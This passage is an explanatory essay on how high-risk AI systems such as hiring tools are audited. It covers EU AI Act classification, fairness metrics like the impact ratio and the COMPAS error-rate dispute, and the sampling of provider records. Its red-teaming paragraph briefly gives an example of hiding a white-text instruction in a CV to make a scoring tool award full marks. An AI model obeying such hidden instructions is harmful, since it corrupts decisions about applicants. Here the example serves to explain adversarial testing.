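# How high-risk AI systems are audited, and whether the law should prescribe a standard audit

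## What an audit of a high-risk AI system is

An audit is a structured check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reasoned conclusion that other people can rely on. The best-known audits are of company accounts. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates their modern history to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Workers' demands for safer conditions later led to safety audits in factories. Audits of artificial intelligence (AI) apply the practice to software that makes or shapes decisions about people, and to the companies that build it. Much of the research on AI audits dates from the 2020s.

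An AI system is high-risk if a law imposes special duties because of how the system is used, for example in hiring, credit, policing or medical devices. An audit checks whether the system and the organisation behind it meet stated requirements, which usually come from that law.

Suppose a software company sells a tool that compares each job application with the job description and gives the applicant a score out of 100. A supermarket chain, a hospital and a town council buy it. The supermarket chain interviews nobody who scores below 60, the hospital's recruiters see a ranking that they may overrule, and the council looks at the scores only when two candidates seem equally good.

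Under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, the software company is the provider, meaning that it develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The three employers are deployers, organisations that use the system in their own work. An employer that builds such a tool for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer under the definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. The division matters to an auditor because the provider holds the training data and the code, while only the employers know who applied and what happened to them.

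### The parts of an audit

Mökander describes auditing as a structured process that compares an entity's past or present behaviour with standards, regulations or norms set in advance. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, also say the process should be systematic, independent and based on evidence. These definitions imply that an audit has five parts.

The auditee is the person, organisation or technical system being examined. For the hiring tool, this could be the provider's engineering department, the scoring model, or the hospital's way of using the scores. A clean result for one is little evidence about the others. For example, a well-built model doesn't help applicants if the supermarket has set its cut-off score carelessly.

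An audit has a criterion, the requirement against which the auditor judges the auditee. It may come from a law, a technical standard or a company's own policy. For the hiring tool, one legal criterion appears in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its preamble describes a duty on providers of high-risk systems to establish practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Without a criterion, an investigator can learn a good deal about the tool but has no basis for concluding that it fails.

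An audit also relies on evidence, such as records of where the training data came from, average scores for men and women, interviews with the engineers, and logs of complaints. The auditor uses this evidence to conclude that the provider meets the requirement, that it does not, or that there is not enough evidence to tell.

The last part is a reader who relies on the conclusion without having seen all the evidence, such as the hospital's purchasing manager, a regulator or perhaps a rejected applicant. How much the reader has to take on trust varies greatly. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who writes about outside assessments of AI developers, proposes asking whether the report's conclusion depended on facts that the report left out. Suppose the provider lets an auditor inspect its code in confidence, and the published report consists of a single sentence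 stating that the auditor found no unlawful bias. The hospital can then only decide whether to trust the auditor. If the report also gives the average score for each group of applicants, the hospital can do some of the judging itself. Buck does not consider the confidential arrangement illegitimate, since companies have secrets they will not publish, but it makes the reader depend far more on the auditor's honesty and skill.

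### Evaluations, impact assessments, red-teaming and certificates

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, found that practitioners and policymakers use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. The techniques overlap, but the terms are worth distinguishing because a provider could advertise its tool as "audited" after doing any of these. Mökander warns that such claims are difficult to verify without a shared meaning.

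An evaluation measures what a system does. An evaluator might find that the hiring tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 81 per cent of applications. An auditor, unlike an evaluator, must decide whether 81 per cent is enough, and may use the evaluation as evidence. Buck makes a similar distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence. He suspects that the two jobs require quite different skills, and finds it odd that widely cited papers on AI auditing conflate them. His examples concern the largest AI developers, but the point also applies to hiring software. A statistician who can measure a gap in scores between two groups may not know whether the law permits it.

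An impact assessment identifies whom a system could harm, and how, before an organisation starts to use it. The AI Act includes one, called the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, deployers must carry it out before use when they are public authorities, or when they use a high-risk system to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their insurance. On that description, the town council would have to write one for the hiring tool, but the supermarket chain would not. Because the deployer assesses its own plans, the exercise lacks the independence that an audit needs.

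In red-teaming, or adversarial testing, testers try to make the system misbehave, for instance by hiding an instruction to award full marks in white text in a CV. Bogen points out that organisations red-team for two reasons. Some want to discover unforeseen harms, which calls for a wide mix of testers who are free to choose their methods. Others want to know whether a particular safeguard works, which a few specialists following a fixed protocol may test better. In either case, finding nothing does not show that the system meets a legal requirement, because the red team may have been weak.

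To certify something is to state formally that it meets a standard. An audit often comes first and provides the grounds for a certificate, but it can also end without one, for example with a list of faults. The AI Act lists certification, testing and inspection among the activities of the bodies that carry out third-party conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that its product meets the Act's requirements. In practice, a certificate differs from an audit in that it gives readers the verdict but usually little of the reasoning.

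Social scientists use the word "audit" in another sense. Since the 1950s they have run field experiments called audit studies, often to detect discrimination. In one that Mökander describes, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered real job advertisements with similar invented résumés, under either white-sounding or black-sounding names. The white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks. Mökander sees a tension between this tradition and professional auditing. Researchers who run audit studies often set out to expose an injustice, while professional auditors in industry have mostly provided reassurance, which the accounting scholar Michael Power called "comfort". A résumé experiment can supply excellent evidence for an audit of a hiring tool. It becomes an audit in the sense used here once someone compares the result with a stated criterion and draws a conclusion.

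### Who carries out the audit, and by what means

In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. The hiring tool's provider might assign an internal team that had no part in building the product. In a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier. The hospital, for example, might send its own specialists to examine the tool before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both provider and deployer checks the system.

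Verma and colleagues criticise internal audits because organisations do them in different ways, seldom share the results, and struggle to persuade the public that the results are credible. Bogen stresses a large advantage of internal auditors, which is their direct access to the system and the people who built it. External auditors may be impartial but see very little of the system. Safety auditors have long depended on the cooperation of the firms they inspect and have often had trouble getting the evidence they need. Mökander expects AI auditors to have the same problems, because intellectual property and privacy law limit what a provider can show them. Even a third-party auditor may be paid by the provider whose system it is judging.

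Auditors use two broad kinds of methods. A process audit examines how an organisation builds and manages a system, through documents, records and interviews. A system test examines the AI system itself, by running it or by inspecting its data, code or parameters. Mökander finds that researchers working on the two approaches seldom talk to each other, and argues that a workable audit needs elements of both.

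### What makes a system "high-risk"

"High-risk" is a legal label that depends on what a system is for, regardless of how well it works. The AI Act applies it to hiring tools, including very good ones, but not to recipe generators.

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways, which the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *High-risk AI systems*. One covers AI in products such as medical devices and toys where EU product safety law already requires a third-party check before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The amending regulation of 2026 narrowed this category. A component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so a feature that only makes a machine more convenient does not qualify.

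The other way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through a list of uses in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The list includes software that marks exams and software that scores people for credit. For policing, the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page describes systems that analyse victim statements, police reports and earlier incidents to assess the risk of domestic violence.

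According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. Putting a human in the loop does not change the classification. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but never for one that profiles people.

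The list covers the hiring tool. The European Commission includes recruitment because it is the main way into the labour market and because employers know far more about the process than candidates do. The Commission's *Employment* page describes a tool that scores and ranks applicants for recruiters who remain free to override it. The Commission still counts that tool as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the recruiters' decisions. The way the hospital uses its tool therefore doesn't change the tool's status. Software that only schedules interviews or only checks a candidate's professional licence against an official register is exempt. A program that helps candidates improve their own CVs is outside the category altogether because the employer isn't involved.

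High-risk systems are legal to sell and use, but they come with duties, most of which do not yet apply in the EU. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules start to apply to the listed uses, including hiring, on 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

### Should the law prescribe the check?

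A law may require a system to be safe or fair without saying how to check that it is. Two auditors could examine the hiring tool in good faith against the same duty to detect and correct bias and reach different conclusions. One might spend a week at the provider's offices, read its bias-testing policy, confirm that the engineers followed it, and conclude that the provider has met its duty. The other might give the tool 2,000 invented applications, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name. If applications with one set of names scored four points lower on average, he might conclude that the provider's practices do not work.

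Legislators could prevent this by mandating a standard audit, a procedure that they or a body they appoint set in advance for every system of a given kind. They could instead state the requirement and let each provider decide how to show that it has met it. A law can also specify the metric (the rule that turns data into a number, such as an error rate) but not the rest of the method, or specify only who the auditor must be. New York City's law on hiring tools requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor, while the AI Act leaves most of the method to providers.

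People who think audits are useful may or may not want the law to prescribe a standard one. Verma and colleagues count the lack of standardised tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI, and call for clear guidelines. But they also note that where the AI Act requires systems to be explainable without specifying how, people can try different methods and see which work. Bogen grants that testing against a defined standard can be very effective at forcing a company to act, but advises policymakers not to pursue such precision at the expense of broader inquiry, which may reveal harms that no standard anticipated. Mökander wants more structured procedures, but reports from the history of safety auditing that they can become box-ticking and give everyone a false sense of security.

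Leaving the audit method open does not always benefit companies either. When the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, legislators acknowledged that the technical standards for showing compliance and the national arrangements for assessing it were late, and that the delay had made compliance more burdensome for companies than expected.

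## How an audit method differs from a metric

If a law prescribes only the metric and leaves the rest of the audit method open, two auditors can use the same metric and still disagree about whether a tool is acceptable.

A metric turns data about a system into a number, such as the gap between the average scores of men and women. It is a mathematical function, so anyone who applies it correctly to the same data gets the same number.

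An audit method is the procedure an auditor follows to choose, gather and test evidence and draw a conclusion from it. It specifies which data to use and whom to get them from, how much access to the system the auditor needs, how large a sample to take, how to test whether chance could have produced the result, and what to conclude.

Two auditors who correctly calculate different numbers from the same finished spreadsheet are using different metrics. If they agree on the number but would have built different spreadsheets, or would draw different conclusions, they are using different methods.

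### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a common metric for discrimination in hiring, and New York City's rules for hiring tools require it. It is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply to the supermarket chain from the earlier example, and the scoring tool selects 90 of the men and 40 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 30 per cent and 20 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67.

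Whether 0.67 is bad depends on the pass mark, which is usually 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, set out this "four-fifths rule" in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A selection procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it, usually by showing that it measures or predicts job performance. The supermarket would have needed to interview eight more women to reach 0.8.

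The rule is only a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and chance could explain it, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of candidates. The guidelines therefore contain a metric, a pass mark and parts of a method.

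In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, Raghavan and Kim analyse the rule as a fairness metric, and count statistical significance and selectivity among its problems. Selectivity is the share of applicants that an employer takes, and the same gap between men and women produces a lower ratio when that share is smaller. At the supermarket, ten more men than women advance out of every hundred applicants of each sex, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67. At an employer that advances 90 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women, the gap is also ten in every hundred, but the ratio is 0.89, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

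The rule's legal basis in the United States has weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, is unconstitutional, and named the Uniform Guidelines as part of that reading. The department objects that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, which in its view pushed them towards racial discrimination. The federal government's personnel office, the OPM, then removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind them too. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the National Law Review reported that none had yet appeared. The EEOC said its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. These developments do not change how the impact ratio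 is calculated, and a city, a state or a company can adopt it without the federal guidelines.

### One metric, two methods

The hospital uses the same tool as the supermarket. Suppose 700 men and 800 women apply there, and 140 men and 160 women advance. Men and women both advance at a rate of 20 per cent, so the impact ratio is 1.00. An auditor can report the tool's impact ratio in at least three ways: for each employer alone, for the two together, or for a sample.

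| Data | Men advancing | Women advancing | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 90 of 300 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| Hospital | 140 of 700 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both pooled | 230 of 1,000 (23%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| A tenth of the supermarket's applicants | 9 of 30 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Pooling the two employers' data moves the tool from below the four-fifths threshold to above it, even though the metric is the same and the arithmetic is correct. A woman who applies to the supermarket faces the same odds as before, but the pooled ratio of 0.87 doesn't show them because the hospital's larger numbers outweigh the supermarket's.

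Pooling can also show a disparity that doesn't exist at any individual employer. Suppose one employer accepts 50 per cent of both male and female applicants, and another accepts 10 per cent of both. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the first, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 42 per cent for men and 18 per cent for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.43.

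The EEOC's guidelines permit pooling in a narrow case. If an employer's figures suggest adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period, or from another employer that used the procedure in the same way and in similar circumstances. The supermarket's results don't qualify, because it rejects everyone who scores below 60, while the hospital's recruiters may overrule the ranking. The hospital's figures are also large enough to analyse by themselves.

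The question is more open in Europe. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act contains no test an auditor could use to decide whether two installations running at the same time are the same system, and so whether evidence about one applies to the other. He proposes counting them as the same only if they perform the same function, must meet the same requirements, and meet them to the same degree. Ferrario offers this as a conceptual proposal, not a tested procedure. Under his proposal, if fairness to women is among the requirements, an auditor would have to measure the supermarket and the hospital separately just to find out whether the evidence from them can be pooled.

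The last row of the table shows what happens when the auditor gets fewer records. The ratio is still 0.67, but it now depends on four women. If one more had advanced, it would have been 0.83. To judge whether chance could explain a gap, analysts of hiring data most often use one of two tests, according to the consultancy DCI Consulting (2010). One is Fisher's exact test. The other is the two-standard-deviation test, or z test, which divides the gap between the two selection rates by the typical size of gap that chance alone would produce if men and women really had the same prospects. For the supermarket's full records the calculation is:

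z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/300 + 1/200)) = 0.10 / 0.040 = 2.5

Of all 500 applicants, a share of 0.26 advanced and 0.74 did not. By convention, analysts stop attributing a gap to chance when z passes about 2. A z of 2.5 means that chance would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about once in 80 tries. With a tenth of the applicants, z drops to 0.8, and chance would produce such a gap more than two times in five. An auditor with the full records would report a disparity that needs explaining, while one with the small sample could honestly report that the evidence is inconclusive, so the required sample size is part of the test's design.

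z is also a metric, since it is a number calculated from data, but the decision to calculate it and let it change the verdict is part of the method. That decision matters for large employers as well. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women advanced, the impact ratio would be 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule, but z would be about 2.8. American courts have used both the four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance, often with opposite results.

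An auditor also has to choose which stage of the hiring process to measure. Suppose the supermarket interviews its 90 men and 40 women and hires 30 men and 20 women. One in ten of the original applicants of each sex gets a job, so the ratio for the whole process is 1.00, while an audit of the scoring tool alone would still give a ratio of 0.67. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" policy, the federal agencies would not usually examine the tool in this case, though the policy has some exceptions.

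### One set of data, several metrics

The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness is an example of the reverse case, in which people analyse the same records but disagree about which number matters. It concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

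In 2016 reporters at the news organisation ProPublica tested whether the scores were biased. They had no access to the program's code, so they worked from public records, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* lists the choices they made. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched those people to court records by name and date of birth, and found when they checked 400 of the records that just under 4 per cent were wrong. They counted people as reoffenders if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They treated medium and high scores alike as "higher risk". All of this is method. For the comparison between races they then calculated three metrics from the records of 7,214 people:

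- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had nevertheless labelled higher risk.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who did reoffend whom COMPAS had labelled low risk.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a higher-risk label who went on to reoffend.

| Metric | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
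| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Share labelled low risk | 41% | 65% |

ProPublica compared error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher-risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to have been labeled lower-risk. Northpointe replied that the right test was positive predictive value, the share of defendants labeled higher-risk who reoffend. That share was about equal for the two groups and, if anything, slightly higher for black defendants.

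Both sides could calculate correctly and still disagree, because the two metrics measure different things. The false positive rate is the chance that a defendant who will not reoffend is wrongly labelled high-risk, which matters to that defendant, while a judge who sees the label needs the positive predictive value, the chance that a defendant labelled high-risk will reoffend. The last row of the table, calculated from ProPublica's counts, shows a third metric, the impact ratio. If a low-risk label is the favourable outcome, the ratio for black defendants is 0.63, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova thinks that equal rates of favourable outcomes across groups are hard to justify as a goal when predicting reoffending, though they may suit hiring and admissions.

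Critics also attacked ProPublica's method because it counted medium scores as higher risk, but that choice does not explain the dispute. When the reporters counted only high scores, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating.

People can easily misquote such figures if they forget what was measured. In *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI audits, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that COMPAS had predicted a 77 per cent higher likelihood of recidivism for black people. ProPublica had found that black defendants were 77 per cent more likely to receive a higher score for violent reoffending, after controlling for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. For reoffending in general, the figure was 45 per cent.

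### Why the metrics must conflict

Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that even a better program could not, in general, satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe. Her proof also uses the base rate p, the share of a group that reoffends.

Take a group of N people. The number who reoffend is pN. The program misses a fraction FNR of them, so the number it correctly flags is:

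true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN

A fraction PPV of all the flagged people are true positives, and the remaining fraction, 1 − PPV, are false alarms. For every true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones:

false positives = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × pN

The false positive rate is this number divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is (1 − p)N. The N cancels, and the result is Chouldechova's identity:

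FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories, including a human judge. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, every term on the right is equal except p/(1 − p), so their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another reoffend, and a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for both. Out of 1,000 people in the first group, 500 reoffend and the program flags 325 of them. With a PPV of 0.6, it must also flag about 217 of the 500 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 0.43. Out of 1,000 people in the second group, 300 reoffend and the program flags 195 of them. It also flags 130 of the 700 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 0.19. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than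 twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group, even though a flag is correct equally often in both groups and the program catches the same share of reoffenders.

An engineer who wants to remove that gap has to accept another one. If both groups have a false positive rate of 0.19 and a false negative rate of 0.35, the PPV rises to 0.78 in the group with the higher base rate and stays at 0.60 in the other, so the same label means different things in each group. If the PPVs and false positive rates are equal instead, the program has to miss 72 per cent of the reoffenders in one group and 35 per cent in the other. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly.

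In the COMPAS data, the base rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With these base rates and a roughly equal PPV for both groups, some gap in the error rates was unavoidable.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2016) reaches a similar result for numerical scores. It starts from calibration, which requires that, for example, 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 in each group reoffend. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do, and require x and y to be the same in both groups. Each group then has to satisfy the equation (1 − p)x + py = p. If the groups have different base rates, their equations are both satisfied only at x = 0 and y = 1, which means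 that everyone who will reoffend scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, and no real program predicts that accurately.

### Why no method can settle which metric is right

A better audit method, with more defendants, cleaner court records and a longer follow-up, would give more accurate estimates of the PPV, error rates and base rates in Chouldechova's identity. But the identity also holds for the exact values, so if the true base rates differ, even perfect data would not remove the conflict between equal PPV and equal error rates.

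Evidence can show whom each choice would harm, and by how much. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives people with a high-risk label a harsher penalty than everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label meant 30 more days in jail, ProPublica's figures would imply that black defendants who did not reoffend spent on average about six days longer in jail than white defendants who did not reoffend. That is a reason to care about false positives, but a judge also has a reason to want a label that means the same thing for every defendant. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one", and further sampling will not show how much weight each reason deserves.

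One serious objection is that the base rates might be wrong. ProPublica measured arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the person arrested. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the true base rates are closer together than the recorded ones, so some of the conflict comes from bad data and a better method could reduce it. This is a good reason for auditors to examine how a data set defines its outcomes. But the conflict disappears only if the true rates are equal, and an auditor cannot assume that for COMPAS or any other system.

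A legislature can also choose the metric. If a statute requires that innocent members of one group be wrongly flagged no more often than innocent members of another, the auditor has to compare false positive rates. The legislature has already answered the ethical question by writing the criterion, and the auditor's method plays no part in it.

### Benchmarks

Benchmarks are hard to classify as either audit methods or metrics. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark for hiring tools might contain 5,000 old applications, experienced recruiters' verdicts on each, and an instruction to report how often the tool agrees with the recruiters. AI developers often quote benchmark scores as though they were plain metrics.

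A benchmark combines a metric with part of a method. Under the spreadsheet test, the rate of agreement is a metric, while selecting the 5,000 applications and deciding to treat the recruiters' verdicts as correct are parts of a method. Somebody did that work once for everyone who later uses the benchmark. The benchmark does not specify the rest of the method, including who runs the test, which version of the tool they run, and what score is good enough. It also does not show whether the provider had already trained the tool on those applications, or whether the 5,000 applicants resemble the people who apply to the hospital.

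Every user of the bundle tests against the same data, which makes their results comparable but also means they inherit the same mistakes. ProPublica published its COMPAS data, and researchers adopted it as a benchmark for new definitions of fairness. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) describes it as perhaps the most widely used data set in the field and identifies an error that other researchers had apparently missed.

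ProPublica wanted to follow each defendant for two years, but its records ended on 1 April 2016, so it should have excluded everyone scored after 1 April 2014. The reporters excluded those who had not reoffended but kept those who had. The sample therefore had 998 too many reoffenders, about 40 per cent more than it should have had. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

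The sampling error affected some metrics more than others. The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein removed none of them, so it does not change. The false negative rate hardly changes, but the positive predictive value falls. Assuming a base rate of 0.362 and unchanged error rates, Chouldechova's identity gives a rough estimate of 0.52 for all defendants together, down from 0.61. The error therefore barely affected ProPublica's main evidence but changed the metric on which Northpointe relied. Chouldechova's base rates of 51 and 39 per cent come from the same flawed sample and are too high, although her proof does not depend on them.

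A law that required providers to report a score on a named benchmark would therefore set the data and the definition of a correct answer for every provider, as well as the metric. Any flaw in the data or the definition would stay in every audit until somebody revised the benchmark.

### Five things a law can fix

Once method and metric are apart, it is possible to be more exact about what a law on audits prescribes. It can fix any of five things:

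- that an audit happens, and how often
- who carries it out, for example an outside firm with a government licence
- the procedure, including whose data count, over what period, and how to test for chance
- the metric
- the pass mark, the value of the metric at which a system meets the requirement.

Legislators can combine these fairly freely. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but sets no pass mark. A law can also provide for procedures without requiring anyone to undergo an audit. The Californian bill SB 813, as it stood in July 2026, would have created a commission to publish standards, procedures and criteria for auditors of AI systems, along with grounds for suspending an auditor's registration. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, the bill would not have obliged companies to commission audits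 or made them liable merely for missing a published standard.

The five are not entirely independent. A pass mark is a value of some metric, so a law cannot set one without choosing the metric. "At least 0.8" is meaningless unless the law also specifies what it measures, such as the impact ratio. Calculating a metric in turn requires a few decisions about data. The impact ratio requires a definition of "selected", which is easy at the supermarket, where a score of 60 gets an applicant an interview. It is much harder at the town council, which looks at the scores only to choose between two equally good candidates.

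Lawmakers can easily leave out the procedure, because a law that names a metric and a pass mark already looks precise. Suppose a law required hiring tools to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and left everything else to the provider. The provider could comply by pooling the hospital's applicants with the supermarket's and reporting the combined ratio of 0.87.

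## Auditing the provider's processes and records

An auditor has to carry out a process audit of the provider to find out how it built the hiring tool and whether anyone there looked for bias before selling it. A figure such as the pooled impact ratio of 0.87 doesn't show either. The auditor can reach a firm conclusion without running the tool.

### Following one requirement through the company

The auditor first sets the scope and the criterion. The scope might cover the version of the tool now on sale and the two years of work behind it, but not the provider's other products or the cut-off scores that employers choose. The criterion is the AI Act's duty to establish practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias. That duty is too broad to test directly, so the auditor looks for the rule the provider uses to try to meet it.

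Suppose the provider trains the tool on old job applications, which its customers send in batches along with their recruiters' verdicts. The provider has a written policy that before engineers train on a batch, an analyst must compare the share of men the recruiters judged suitable with the share of women. If the gap exceeds five percentage points, the head of data must decide whether to correct the batch, reject it or use it unchanged, and must write down why.

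The auditor then identifies who wrote the policy, who makes the comparison and who can overrule the analyst. If the head of data is also responsible for releasing the tool on time, the auditor has reason to look closely at the batches she approved.

The auditor next collects the policy, the log of batches, the analyst's comparisons and the head of data's decisions. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which sets out an early procedure for audits inside AI companies, notes that such documents are sometimes spread across several teams or missing. It suggests that the auditor may then have the team write them retroactively. A description written for the audit can explain how the tool works now, but it is poor evidence that anyone checked a batch eighteen months ago.

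The auditor interviews staff to learn how they understand the policy. Financial auditors do this with a walkthrough, in which they follow a single transaction through the whole company, using the same documents and software as the staff. Here the auditor would follow one batch of data from its arrival to the training run and question each person who handles it. The auditor might ask the analyst what she does when a customer's file leaves out the applicants' sex. If she enters "no gap found", the auditor has identified a flaw in the policy from a single record.

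The auditor then draws a sample of batches. For each batch, the auditor looks for the comparison and checks its date against the date of the training run. If the gap exceeded five points, the auditor also looks for the written decision.

Suppose the auditor finds three deviations. One comparison lacks a signature, and the analyst made another the day after training began. In the third, the gap was eleven points, and the engineers trained on the batch without a decision from the head of data. The missing signature is a clerical fault. The late comparison defeats the purpose of checking before training, although its result may show that no harm followed. The policy exists to catch gaps like the eleven-point one, and if nobody at the company had noticed the lapse, the auditor might conclude that the provider does not meet its duty. The report should give the scope, the criterion, the sample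 size and sampling method, each deviation with its grade, and the conclusion.

### A well-designed check and a check that staff carry out

Auditors call a measure like the batch comparison a control. The clearest account of how to test one is *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing financial controls from the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US. The standard distinguishes a control's design from its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect the relevant errors when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people do carry it out that way.

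A control can have either property without the other. The provider's policy might be sensible, but the analyst might skip every third batch because she is short of time. Or the policy might only require her to count the men and women in each batch, which she could do faultlessly for years while the recruiters' verdicts in those batches favoured men. An auditor who sampled her records would find no errors, because sampling shows only whether people perform a check, not whether the check is useful.

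The PCAOB standard also ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never sufficient by itself. For the hiring tool, the strongest test is therefore to redo the comparison from the customer's original file and check whether the result matches the analyst's figure.

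The standard treats automated controls as generally less risky, as long as the company's wider IT controls are effective. For example, if the provider's software blocks a training run until someone enters a comparison, the auditor can test the block, find out who can switch it off, and examine fewer records.

The analogy with accounting is weak in one respect, because judging the design of a bias check takes more discretion than judging the design of a payment check. A financial auditor checking an invoice usually knows what the right figure would be, but no comparable authority has settled how large a gap between men and women is tolerable.

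### How many records to sample

Suppose the provider has used 1,400 batches in two years. The auditor cannot inspect them all, but wants to show that staff broke the policy in fewer than 5 per cent of them.

If staff had broken it in exactly 5 per cent, a record drawn at random would have a 0.95 chance of being clean. The chance that 59 such records would all be clean is:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If the true deviation rate were 5 per cent or more, the chance of finding no deviations in a sample of 59 records would be less than one in twenty. Auditors therefore say that 59 records without a deviation support, at 95 per cent confidence, a deviation rate below 5 per cent. With 58 records the chance is 0.051, which is slightly too high. In general, the auditor needs the smallest sample size n for which (1 − r)^n is no more than 0.05, where r is the rate to rule out.

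A single deviation raises the price considerably, because the auditor must then add the chance of finding exactly one to the chance of finding none:

| Deviation rate to rule out | Records needed if none deviates | Records needed if one deviates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

An auditor who finds one deviation among 59 records can therefore rule out only deviation rates of about 8 per cent or more. Drawing another 34 records to reach 93 is legitimate only if the auditor planned for it, because a second chance makes the provider more likely to pass.

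The calculation holds only if the auditor draws the records at random. If the provider picks them, 59 clean records prove very little. A rate below 5 per cent could also still mean almost 70 unchecked batches out of 1,400, and these might all come from one customer. If the supermarket chain had supplied 40 batches and the analyst had checked none of them, a random sample of 59 would miss all 40 about one time in six. An auditor who suspects that the unchecked batches are concentrated in one customer should sample each customer separately.

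The 5 per cent refers to breaches of the policy and is not an estimate of how often the tool treats an applicant unfairly.

### What the main frameworks require

The procedure of Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, dates from 2020, when companies had published many statements of AI principles and had few ways of checking themselves against them. It therefore takes the company's own principles as the criterion. It has five stages:

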